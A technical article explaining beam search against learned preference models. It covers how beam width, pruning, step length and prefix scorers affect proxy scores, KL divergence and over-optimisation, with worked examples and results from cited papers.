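# Beam search against a learned preference model: beam width, pruning and over-optimisation

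## The generator, the preference model and the beam

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the draw, the same question can produce many different answers, some better than others. Beam search uses this variety by keeping several unfinished answers at once, ranking them with a second model, deleting the low-ranked ones and continuing the rest. If the second model has learned from people's choices between answers, the search steers the text towards what people tend to choose, without retraining the language model.

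Here the language model is the *generator*, and the distribution of answers it produces without steering is the *base distribution*. An unfinished answer is a *prefix*. The ranking model is the *scorer*, and its output is the *proxy score*, because it stands in for the answer's *true quality*, which is harder to measure. The two usually agree well enough to make the search worthwhile, but they can diverge. *Over-optimisation* means raising the proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising or begins to fall.

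### Learning a score from comparisons

A *preference model*, also known as a reward model, learns from people's choices of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 such choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then added a small output layer to a language model that could already write summaries. The layer turns the model's internal state into a single number, and they trained the model to give the higher number to the summary the person had picked.

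The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between numbers and choices. If answers i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

Training adjusts the preference model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

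*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a small example. People prefer answer 2 to answer 1 nine times in ten, and answer 3 to answer 1 two times in three. The odds are 9 to 1 and 2 to 1, so the formula fits if answer 1 scores 0, answer 2 scores log 9 (about 2.20) and answer 3 scores log 2 (about 0.69). The gap between answers 2 and 3 is then about 1.50, so people should prefer answer 2 to answer 3 nine times in eleven, or about 82% of the time. Training stops widening the gap between answers 1 and 2 at 2.20 because, beyond that point, the extra penalty on the one choice in ten that favoured answer 1 outweighs the reduced penalty on the other nine.

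The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to all three scores changes none of the predictions, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon's team set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. The choice of zero point doesn't affect the search, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

### Why the score is a proxy

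A preference model can be quite trustworthy on ordinary pairs of answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, compared score gaps with people's choices and found that models trained only on helpfulness data matched the Bradley–Terry prediction very well. The paper limits that trust to answers like those in the training data, with scores in the range tested. It also reports that accuracy fell when both answers in a pair scored high, which is a problem for search because it ends up among high-scoring answers.

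People often disagree about which label is right. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Stiennon's team trained and monitored its labellers closely, and its researchers agreed with them 77% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. A model that reproduced its labels perfectly would also reproduce these disagreements.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them and that they do not depend on the annotator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that they are often violated in practice. If half the readers want a short answer and half want a thorough one, the score can only be a compromise.

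The model may also reward features that merely correlate with quality. In 2020, Stiennon's team had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When such an edit also made the summary shorter, their larger preference model favoured the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference models, including one then at the top of a standard leaderboard, and still found biases involving length, flattery of the user and overconfidence. Training some of the newer models to stop rewarding long answers had over-corrected them, so that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Accuracy also dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included an admission of uncertainty.

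In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from pairs in which people had preferred the shorter or plainer answer. Five preference models agreed with people in 20% to 51% of cases, where chance agreement is 50%. Because the pairs were chosen to be hard, these figures don't measure everyday accuracy. They do show that the models often favour longer or more elaborate answers that people like less, and a search that generates many candidates will eventually produce such answers.

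Researchers check true quality in three ways, whose results are not interchangeable. They can ask human raters or use a *held-out judge*, a model that took no part in the search, which is inexpensive to run but may share the scorer's biases. In mathematics and similar fields, they can compare the result with a known correct answer, which shows whether it is correct but does not measure anything else a reader might care about.

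### The search, step by step

Beam search has two main settings. The *beam width*, b, is the number of prefixes that survive each round, and m is the number of continuations that the generator writes for each survivor. Their product, n = bm, is the *pool size*, the number of candidates that compete in one round. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, give the procedure in essentially this form:

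1. Start from the prompt, with b empty prefixes.
2. Expand: the generator samples m continuations of each prefix, which makes n candidates.
3. Score: the scorer gives each candidate a number.
4. Prune: keep the b candidates with the highest numbers and delete the others.
5. Repeat from the second step until every surviving candidate is a finished answer, then return the one with the highest proxy score.

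*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) gives typical settings for mathematics problems. Its searches keep 4 prefixes and generate 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. With 8 continuations per prefix, each round produces 32 candidates and discards 28.

The ranking covers the whole pool, so all b survivors may descend from a single parent. A finished answer stays in the pool and keeps its place only while its score is among the top b. Plain beam search cannot recover a prefix after deleting it, unlike search methods that can return to a branch they left earlier.

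Papers also differ in how they end the search. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) stops after at most 24 rounds and returns the highest-scoring finished solution that contains a clearly marked final answer. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, return all b finished solutions and measure *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of them is correct. Coverage does not measure the final selection, which is where an overrated answer can win.

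"A wider beam" is also ambiguous. If m stays fixed, doubling b doubles both the pool and the work. If n stays fixed, doubling b halves m, so the search follows more prefixes but tries fewer continuations of each. Papers use both designs, and results from one may not hold for the other.

The description so far has left open how long a step is.

- A step can be one token. In the classical version the search considers every token in the vocabulary as a continuation, with no sampling at all. With b = 1 this becomes greedy decoding, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes: the search takes the top-ranked token each time.
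- It can be a chunk of fixed length, as in the method of Zhou's team.
- It can be a reasoning step, such as one line of a worked solution. Yu and his co-authors use the line break as the boundary.
- It can be the entire answer. The generator then writes n complete answers independently, the scorer ranks them once, and the search returns the winner.

The last case is called *best-of-n*. In the notation above, it is a search with b = 1, m = n and a single step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for it.

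Best-of-n is a useful baseline for beam search because it can generate the same amount of text without pruning any prefixes. For answers ten steps long, best-of-32 generates 320 steps and calls the scorer 32 times. A beam search with b = 4 and m = 8 also generates 320 steps, but it calls the scorer 320 times and, after the first step, extends only prefixes that ranked well. Whether this improves the answers depends on how well the scorer ranks unfinished text.

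### Scorers for finished and unfinished text

The oldest option needs no second model, because the generator already assigns a probability to each token. The sum of the log-probabilities gives the *likelihood* of any prefix or finished answer. Likelihood measures how typical a text is of the generator, not how good it is. Stiennon's team compared pairs of summaries from models already trained on human feedback. Likelihood under their earlier models matched the labellers' choices at most 50% of the time, no better than chance, while their preference model matched them 62% of the time.

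A preference model is a natural scorer for best-of-n because both work with complete answers. Beam search, however, needs scores for partial answers, and Stiennon's model gives a reward only for an entire summary. The software will still return a number for half a summary, but training gave that number no clear meaning if people never compared half-summaries.

One way round this is to recover a score from a generator that has itself learned from preferences. Call the generator before that training the untuned model and afterwards the tuned model. For a prompt x and answer y, Zhou's team write the reward as

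r(x, y) = β log [π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives to the answer, β is a constant and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The last term is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the ranking. The first term is a sum over tokens, so it exists for any prefix. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, supply the theory behind this and argue that searching such a tuned model for likely text amounts to searching over the reward that it has implicitly learned. So even a likelihood search can be a search against human preferences, if preference training shaped the likelihoods.

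A *value model* scores unfinished text by predicting the final reward that a prefix will lead to. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines the target as the expected reward when a reference generator completes the text. To train such a model for mathematics, Yu and his co-authors sampled 50 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. The trained model estimates, from any point in a solution, the chance that the final answer will be right. A value model can also take a preference model's score as its target, in which case it predicts that proxy score, including its errors.

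A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution and is trained on labels that mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that these labels show whether a step is sound, which doesn't necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path. A true but pointless line of algebra should get a high score from a process reward model but might get a low one from a value model.

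One search can use two scorers, say a value model to prune prefixes and a preference model to choose among the finished answers.

### A tree with three openings

Suppose a generator has written three alternative openings to an answer, A, B and C. A value model gives each opening a prefix score between 0 and 1, and a preference model will later score the finished answers from roughly 0 to 10. For each opening, the table lists the completion with the highest proxy score. The completion's true quality, which the search has no access to, is on the same scale as the preference model's score.

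| Opening | Prefix score | Proxy score of best completion | True quality of that completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0.7 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0.4 | 8 | 2 |

For simplicity, we assume the search finds the best completion of every opening it keeps. With a width of 1, it keeps A and returns an answer with a proxy score of 5 and a true quality of 6. With a width of 2, it keeps A and B and returns B's completion, which has a higher proxy score of 6 and a higher true quality of 7. With a width of 3, nothing is pruned at this stage, and the search returns C's completion, which has the highest proxy score, 8, but a true quality of 2.

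Anyone watching only the proxy score sees 5, 6, 8 and concludes that more width is better. True quality runs 6, 7, 2.

The preference model would overrate C's completion at any width, but at widths 1 and 2 pruning removed C before the model could score its completion. The prefix ranking protected the result at those widths because it was a poor forecast of the best proxy score, placing C last even though C led to the highest one.

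This kind of luck is unreliable. If the true quality of C's completion were 9 instead of 2, the numbers available to the search would be unchanged and it would make the same choices at every width. But width 3 would now return the best of the three answers, and width 2 would discard it.

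## How beam width raises the score

In the tree with three openings, each extra unit of width raised the proxy score of the returned answer. This happened partly because the largest of many numbers tends to exceed the largest of a few. The rest of the increase came from repeated selection, because beam search selects at every step and starts each one from the candidates it kept at the previous step.

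### One selection from a pool

Best-of-n is the simplest case because it selects only once. Suppose the scores of a generator's answers to one prompt are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the mean. One random answer scores 0 on average. The best of 4 averages about 1.03, the best of 16 about 1.77, the best of 100 about 2.51 and the best of 1,000 about 3.24.

These values come from an integral that *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives in a general form. For the largest of n draws it reduces to

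E_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. One of the n draws lands at x, the other n − 1 all fall below it, and the integral averages x over every place where that can happen.

The gains shrink quickly. Going from 1 answer to 4 adds 1.03 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73. For a large pool of n answers, the total gain is about √(2 log n) standard deviations. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation in its analysis of beam search, but it overestimates the gain for the pool sizes that most searches use. At n = 16, it gives 2.35 instead of 1.77. Chen and Tyler (1999) found a closer approximation, Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)), which gives 1.76.

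Real scores may not be normally distributed. For instance, a scorer that outputs probabilities can't go above 1, so its gains run out sooner. But the winner's rank doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the winner of a pool of n outscores a fresh answer from the same generator with probability at most n/(n+1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. This probability is based on the scorer's own scores, so it doesn't measure what people would prefer.

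### Selection at every step

Now suppose an answer has ten steps, and each step adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the final score, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The total then has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16 points. Best-of-16 gains 1.77 standard deviations, or 5.6 points. A search that writes 16 versions of each step and keeps the best one gains 1.77 points per step, or 17.7 in total. Both searches generate 160 steps.

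The difference arises because best-of-n selects among whole answers, and an answer with an excellent fourth step usually has some mediocre steps too. Stepwise selection builds an answer from the best version of each step. In this model, its advantage is a factor of √T for an answer of T steps. Best-of-n would need a pool of roughly 50 million complete answers to gain 17.7 points.

The additive model overstates the advantage of stepwise selection because it assumes that the scorer can measure each step's contribution immediately and that a good step never makes the next one harder. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, measured a smaller advantage. Their generator samples several fixed-length blocks of text, a value model picks one, and the generator continues from there, which is beam search with b = 1. In one experiment they used reply length as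 the reward, so that there was no doubt the score measured what it should. Choosing among 6 blocks at a time produced replies about as long as those from best-of-50. The additive model predicts this match when replies are about three blocks long.

### How far selection moves the output

Every scorer has its own scale, so a gain in score is a poor measure of how hard a search has selected. *KL divergence* provides a common unit. It is the average, over the answers that the search returns, of

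log [P_selected(y) / P_base(y)],

where P_base(y) is the probability of answer y under the base distribution and P_selected(y) is its probability after selection. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If selection made every answer it returned e times as likely as before (about 2.72 times), the divergence would be 1 nat.

For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

To derive it, we rank all the generator's possible answers by proxy score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the probability of an answer there by that factor. With n = 16, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The average of log u over the selected answers is −1/n, so the average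 of log(n·u^(n−1)) is log n − (n−1)/n.

The derivation treats answers as a continuum in which no answer is sampled twice, and the formula is exact under that assumption. Real text has a finite list of possible answers, and Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is then only an upper bound, although earlier papers had commonly used it as an equality. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However large n becomes, selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16.

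They also showed that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ if no single answer has a probability above δ. The most likely wording of a long reply might have a probability of one in a million, which would put the error at n = 16 below 0.0005 nats. The formula can be badly wrong for a question with a one-word answer, because most of the pool will be duplicates.

| Pool size n | Average top score, in standard deviations | KL from the formula, in nats | Highest possible average score at that KL |
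|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 |

The last column again assumes normal scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) recall in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that reweighting each answer by an exponential of its score raises the average score the most for a given divergence. With normal scores, this shifts the whole distribution upwards, and a shift of d standard deviations produces a divergence of d²/2 nats. Best-of-n gets more than nine-tenths of the possible gain at the same divergence for every size in the table.

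### The same tokens spent two ways

For repeated selection, Mudgal and colleagues use a bound that multiplies the best-of-n formula by the number of choices. If the search picks the best of m blocks each time, then

KL ≤ (log m − (m−1)/m) × E[⌈answer length / block length⌉],

where the half-brackets mean rounding up and E is an average over the answers that the search produces. Beirami and colleagues supply the proof. The divergence of a sequence is the sum of the divergences of its successive parts, each given what came before, and no part can contribute more than one best-of-m selection. The average runs over steered answers, not ordinary ones, so a scorer that favours long answers also raises the limit.

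For a 160-token answer, best-of-16 generates 2,560 tokens and moves the output by at most 1.84 nats. A search that builds the answer from ten blocks of 16 tokens, choosing the best of 16 candidates for each block, generates the same number of tokens but can move the output by up to 18.4 nats.

The search may not reach this limit. A 16-token block has far fewer likely versions than a 160-token answer, so duplicates are more common and each choice may contribute well under 1.84 nats. Still, the tenfold difference in the limit comes only from when the selection happens, since the generator and the number of tokens are the same. Mudgal's team restricted their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because they expected clear signs of overfitting to the scorer beyond that point.

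In the additive model, stepwise selection scores no higher than best-of-n at the same divergence, but it uses fewer tokens. At 18.4 nats the highest possible average is about 6.1 standard deviations of the total score, and ten best-of-16 choices reach 5.6, or 92% of it. A single best-of-16 choice also reaches 92% of the highest possible average at its divergence of 1.84 nats. Mudgal's length experiment is consistent with this, since choosing among 6 blocks matched best-of-50 in both length and estimated divergence.

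The KL divergence doesn't depend on how good the scorer is. A scorer that ranked blocks alphabetically would produce the same divergence as an excellent one, but without improving the output. KL divergence measures the amount of selection, while how much the extra score improves the output depends on the scorer's errors among the highest-scoring candidates.

### Beam width, continuations and step length

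All the stepwise examples so far used b = 1, so a search can select very strongly even when its beam width, in the strict sense, is only 1. The three settings affect the search differently.

The number of continuations per candidate, m, determines how heavily each round prunes, because the search keeps b of bm candidates, or one in m. If m = 1, no round prunes anything, and the search becomes best-of-b, with one selection at the end. Widening the beam at fixed m has a smaller effect. With m = 4 and b = 1, the candidate kept in each round averages 1.03 standard deviations above the pool mean. With b = 2, the search keeps the top two of eight, which average 1.42 and 0.85, or 1.14 together. As b grows, this average approaches a limit of 1.27, the mean of the top quarter.

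At a fixed pool size, a wider beam selects less severely. A pool of eight gives a survivor at 1.42 when b = 1, but survivors averaging 1.14 when b = 2 and 0.73 when b = 4.

The same asymmetry holds for whole answers. Without pruning, a search of T steps would grow b·m^T complete paths, and each path would match a given answer with that answer's base probability. Pruning only removes paths, so the search can make an answer at most b·m^T times as likely, which limits the divergence to log b + T log m. For T = 10, doubling the width adds 0.69 nats to this limit, while doubling m adds 6.9.

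In the additive model, there is no reason to keep more than one prefix. Each step's contribution is independent of the past, so a prefix that is behind has no better prospects than the leader, and a search with b = 1 and m = 32 does at least as well as one with b = 4 and m = 8. A wider beam helps when prefix scores predict final scores poorly and a lower-ranked prefix has better continuations than the leader, as opening B did in the tree with three openings.

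Block length determines how many times the search selects. Halving it doubles the number of choices and roughly doubles the limit on divergence without generating more tokens, though the scorer has to run twice as often. In one comparison, Mudgal and colleagues fixed the number of blocks per choice at 4, 8 or 16 and varied the selection pressure only by changing block length. When they trained the scorer on helpfulness and harmlessness, shorter blocks generally had a lower win rate with a held-out judge than longer blocks at the same estimated divergence.

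Papers often change several of these settings together. Dalal and colleagues sample k continuations from each of k prefixes, which gives a pool of k² candidates. Increasing the width from 2 to 4 therefore expands the pool from 4 candidates to 16 and halves the share that survive. At a width of 1, their search draws only one continuation and has nothing to choose between, whereas Mudgal's searches, also of width 1, choose among several blocks at every step.

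### When a wider beam returns a lower score

With best-of-n, adding answers to a pool can't lower the maximum score. Khalaf and colleagues rely on this in their analysis, where a higher n always means a higher expected proxy score and a higher divergence. Widening the beam doesn't give the same guarantee for any single prompt.

Suppose the scorer gives opening A 0.9 and opening B 0.8. At a width of 1, the search keeps only A. A's best continuation scores just 0.6 as a prefix, but nothing competes with it, and the finished answer gets a proxy score of 9. At a width of 2, the search keeps both openings. B has two continuations that score 0.8 and 0.7, and these push A's continuation off the beam. Their finished answers score 6 and 5, so the wider search returns the 6. At a width of 3, all three continuations would fit, and the score would return to 9.

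The fall occurred because the prefix scores ranked B's continuations above A's, although A's led to the higher final score. It doesn't require an error in the final scorer. If the prefix with the best reachable ending always had the highest prefix score, beam width could not cause this fall.

Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022), in *Beam Search*, measured how common such reversals are in the 15-puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid. They ran 100 puzzles at every width from 30 to 1,000 and counted the widths that returned a longer solution, in moves, than the width just below. On average 30% did, with a range from 5% to 44% across puzzles. Solutions still tended to get shorter as the beam widened. The 30% doesn't carry over to text, because the puzzle has exact solution lengths and no learned scorer, but the mechanism requires only a fixed number of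 places in the beam and an imperfect forecast.

They call the intruders *cuckoo nodes*, after the chicks that push other birds' eggs out of the nest. They also point to a second cause, the stopping rule. Ordinary beam search stops at the first depth where it finds a solution, even if a better one lies further down. Text generators have a similar problem. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) describes a stopping rule in widely used software, including Hugging Face's Transformers library. The search ends once the number of finished candidates equals the beam width, b, and it discards any unfinished ones. Changing b in such software therefore changes both when the search stops and which candidates it keeps.

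Lemons's team also built *monobeam*, a version whose results can't get worse as the beam widens. It numbers the places on the beam and fills them in order. The first place takes the best continuation of the prefix previously in first place. The second takes the best remaining continuation of the first two prefixes, and so on. In the example above, A's continuation keeps the first place, B's stronger continuation takes the second, and the search returns the 9. *Rectangle Search* (2023) explains that this ordering preserves every solution a narrower beam would have found. The guarantee also requires monobeam to keep searching until no prefix on the beam could beat the best solution found.

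In exchange, monobeam sometimes has to pass over a better continuation because its parent is too far down the beam. On the standard 15-puzzle, it generally found longer solutions than ordinary beam search at the smallest widths and caught up as the beam widened. With uneven move costs, it often did better than ordinary beam search. A text search that samples its continuations would also need to use the same random draws at both widths. Otherwise the two runs explore different trees, and either can score higher by chance. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the proxy score, so a monotonic search could still return opening C's overrated completion from the earlier tree.

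A better-known result about wide beams concerns a different failure. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, studied searches that used the generator's own likelihood as the score, in translation, summarisation and image captioning. Wider beams found more probable outputs, but the outputs eventually got worse. In English-to-German translation, BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human reference translation, rose from 25.27 at width 1 to 26.11 at width 5, then fell to 21.38 at width 250.

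Cohen and Beck explain where the extra likelihood came from. They call any choice of token other than the most probable one a *discrepancy* and measure its size by the gap in log-probability, so a gap of 2.30 means the chosen token is ten times less probable than the top one. A narrow beam soon drops a prefix that starts with such a token. A wide beam can keep it until a run of very predictable tokens makes up the loss and its total log-probability exceeds that of a more ordinary sentence.

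Early discrepancies weren't always harmful. At a width of 5, Cohen and Beck found 386 German translations whose first token was not the most probable one. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation and 169 scored worse. As the beam widened further, most of the additional early discrepancies appeared in translations that had got worse, and these discrepancies tended to have larger gaps. Capping either the gap or the rank of the tokens the search could choose removed the decline.

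## How pruning partial answers loses good ones

The wide translation beams failed because they kept weak prefixes whose completions then had the highest total likelihood. Pruning can also cause the opposite error, by removing a prefix that would have led to the best answer. How often this happens depends mostly on how well the prefix scores predict the quality of the finished answer. Training a preference model on complete answers doesn't teach it to predict this from a partial one.

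### Ranking unfinished answers

The four usual ways to score a prefix differ in what they cost and in the mistakes they tend to make.

| Prefix score | Needed beforehand | Work for each candidate | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model, applied directly | Nothing more | One scorer call | Judges half an answer as if it were a whole one |
| Value model | Many finished answers with known rewards | One scorer call | Undervalues a prefix that usually ends badly but can end very well |
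| Process reward model | Labels for individual steps | One scorer call | Favours a sound step that leads nowhere |
| Completing the prefix and scoring the result | Nothing more | Writing the rest of the answer, then one scorer call | Mistakes a lucky completion for a good prefix |

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, applied a preference model directly. At each position their method takes the generator's k most likely tokens, adds each one to the text so far and computes

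score(v) = LM(v | text so far) + w · r(text so far + v),

where LM is the generator's own output for token v, r is the preference model's score for the lengthened prefix and w sets how much that score counts. The greedy version keeps the token with the highest total, so it is a search with b = 1 and m = k. With k = 10, every token of the answer costs ten calls to the preference model.

On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The same preference model guided the search and measured the result, so this is a gain in proxy score. The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, even though a larger w makes the search follow the preference model more closely. The model's prefix scores evidently predicted its own final scores poorly. Khanov and his co-authors suspect that a large weight favours short-term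 reward at the expense of the reply as a whole.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that training on complete answers leaves the prefix scores undetermined. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the scores of complete answers, so changing the prefix scores doesn't affect it. A model could fit the data perfectly by giving the right score to every finished answer and 0 to every prefix, but it would give the search no guidance until the last token.

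A real network won't behave that badly, because it gives similar scores to similar texts. In the tests that Rashid and colleagues ran, ARGS still did better than unguided sampling. Their own method trains the preference model on prefixes as well. It cuts both answers in a pair to the same length and assumes that the beginning of the preferred answer is also the better beginning. They measured the results with a separate preference model trained on full answers, averaging over 100 prompts:

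| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback (general instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Model trained on prefixes | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries. In dialogue it improved on ARGS by 0.09, which is less than the standard error of either score. Best-of-10, which never scores a prefix, did best on two of the three tasks, and GPT-4, as judge, also preferred its answers on those two. Best-of-10 adds nine times the computation needed to generate one answer. Guidance by the prefix-trained model added 4.3 times the generator's computation for summaries, where the generator was small, but only 0.47 times in dialogue, where the generator was about 20 times the size of the scorer.

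The inherited labels can be wrong. If the losing answer went wrong only in its last sentence, its first half may have been as good as the winner's, or better. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) therefore drops a pair of prefixes from the training data when a preference model ranks them in the opposite order from the full answers. That removes some bad labels, but the check itself relies on a preference model to rank unfinished text.

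Value models avoid the problem by learning to forecast how a partial answer will turn out, but training them takes more resources. *Value-Guided Search* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter value model trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces. Rashid and colleagues point out that the training may have to be repeated, because the completions it uses come from one particular generator. A new generator needs new completions and a retrained value model, whereas a preference model can move from one generator to another.

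*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* reports that a process reward model estimated the value of partial solutions poorly, and that tree search using it didn't significantly beat best-of-n. The test used only 23 problems, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

Completing each prefix lets the preference model score the kind of text it was trained on, but it requires much more generation. In the ten-step search with b = 4 and m = 8, completing every candidate once would add 1,440 steps to the original 320. A single completion is also a noisy test of a prefix. Suppose one prefix leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. One completion of each ranks them correctly in 36% of cases and wrongly in 16%. In the other 48%, both succeed or both fail, so the completions don't show which prefix is better.

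### A fixed number or a fixed distance

Standard beam search keeps the b highest-scoring prefixes, regardless of how far apart their scores are. Suppose five prefixes score 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.40. With b = 2, the search deletes the third because it is 0.01 behind the second, a gap that is probably much smaller than the scorer's error. With b = 5, it keeps the last prefix even though it scores far below the others.

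The alternative is to keep every prefix whose score is within a set distance of the best. A distance of 0.05 keeps four of these five. If the scores had been 0.90, 0.40 and 0.39, it would have kept only one. The search therefore does more computation when more prefixes score close to the best, which makes the total unpredictable. If scores stay close together, the number of prefixes kept can multiply by m in every round, so in practice the search also needs a maximum width.

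Choosing the distance requires knowing what a gap in score means. With enough data, a gap between two prefixes' scores under the prefix-trained model of Rashid and colleagues can be converted into a probability, as Bradley–Terry does for finished answers. A prefix that scores 1.10 below the best one has a 25% chance of belonging to the preferred answer when the two are compared, so a distance of 1.10 keeps every prefix with at least that chance. When an ordinary preference model is applied to prefixes, the same conversion isn't guaranteed to give the right probabilities.

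A distance rule keeps prefixes that score slightly below the best one, but it can still delete a good prefix whose score is far too low. In the tree with three openings, C had a prefix score of 0.4 and A had 0.9, so any distance below 0.5 would have deleted C, even in the version where C led to the best answer.

### Wider searches that fall behind independent sampling

Yu and colleagues measured how much pruning harms results in mathematics. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to generate answers to problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition questions. They tested both outcome-trained value models and process reward models as scorers. The figures here are from the 2025 preprint; a later version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* under the new title *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang,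 2026).

The experiment compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes solutions independently, without pruning. Each method returned from 1 to 32 solutions. Beam search's candidate pool was always eight times the beam width, so a search that returned 32 solutions chose among 256 candidates in each round. Beam search generated far more text than repeated sampling to return the same number of solutions.

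The search had higher coverage than repeated sampling when there were few solutions, but its lead shrank as the number grew, and repeated sampling eventually overtook it. This happened with both generators, both problem sets and both types of scorer.

Beam search's lead over independent sampling at small sizes can disappear at larger ones because pruning can discard every good path. If the generator solves a problem 10% of the time, a search with even a mediocre scorer can beat a single independent attempt. But the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is 97%, and to match that, the search must keep at least one good path in at least 97% of its runs. If each pruning round has a 95% chance of keeping a good path, independently of the others, a search with ten rounds keeps one only 60% of the time. Widening the beam raises the chance of keeping a good path in each round,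 but a consistent error in the scorer can still remove all the good paths at once.

Yu and his co-authors then separated failures of generation from failures of selection. In a selection failure, the generator writes at least one usable candidate, but the scorer ranks every usable candidate too low to be kept. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, so ranking the existing candidates better would have helped more than improving the generator. The scorers did worse on harder problems and on problems unlike their training data, where a user would most want the search to help.

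The preprint also tests two ways of relying less on the scorer. One picks the survivors at random, giving higher-scoring prefixes a better chance, instead of always taking the top b. In the tree with three openings, a width-1 search that picked in proportion to the prefix scores would keep C one time in five, whereas ordinary pruning would never keep it. The other method generates one completion of each candidate to help with the choice. Both methods made selection more accurate, but the preprint measures that gain at the selection step, so it doesn't establish that the full search would end with higher coverage.

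Coverage also doesn't account for the final choice of a single answer. Suppose repeated sampling returns 3 correct solutions out of 32 and the search returns 20 out of 32. Both have covered the problem, but choosing the right answer from the search's solutions is much easier. A search could therefore have lower coverage across a problem set and still produce the better single answer more often. These results do show that the search prunes correct solutions that independent sampling would have found.

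### An exact value model can still mislead the search

A better scorer does not always fix this. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which the value model is exactly right and beam search still fails unless the beam is enormous.

Answers in the example are strings of H binary digits, where H is even, and the generator picks each digit by a fair coin flip. The reward has three cases:

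- A string that starts with 0 and has only 0s in its second half earns 1.
- Any string that starts with 1 earns 2^(1−H/2).
- Every other string earns 0.

With H = 20, a string that starts with 1 earns 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, which has a probability of 1/1,024. The exact expected reward for a prefix of up to ten digits is therefore 1/512 if it starts with 1 and 1/1,024 if it starts with 0.

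So every prefix that starts with 1 ranks above every prefix that starts with 0. By the tenth digit, 512 prefixes start with 1, enough to fill any beam of width 512 or less. The search then drops every path to the full reward and returns an answer worth 1/512. In general, it fails at every width up to 2^(H/2−1), which is 524,288 for H = 40 and about 560 trillion for H = 100.

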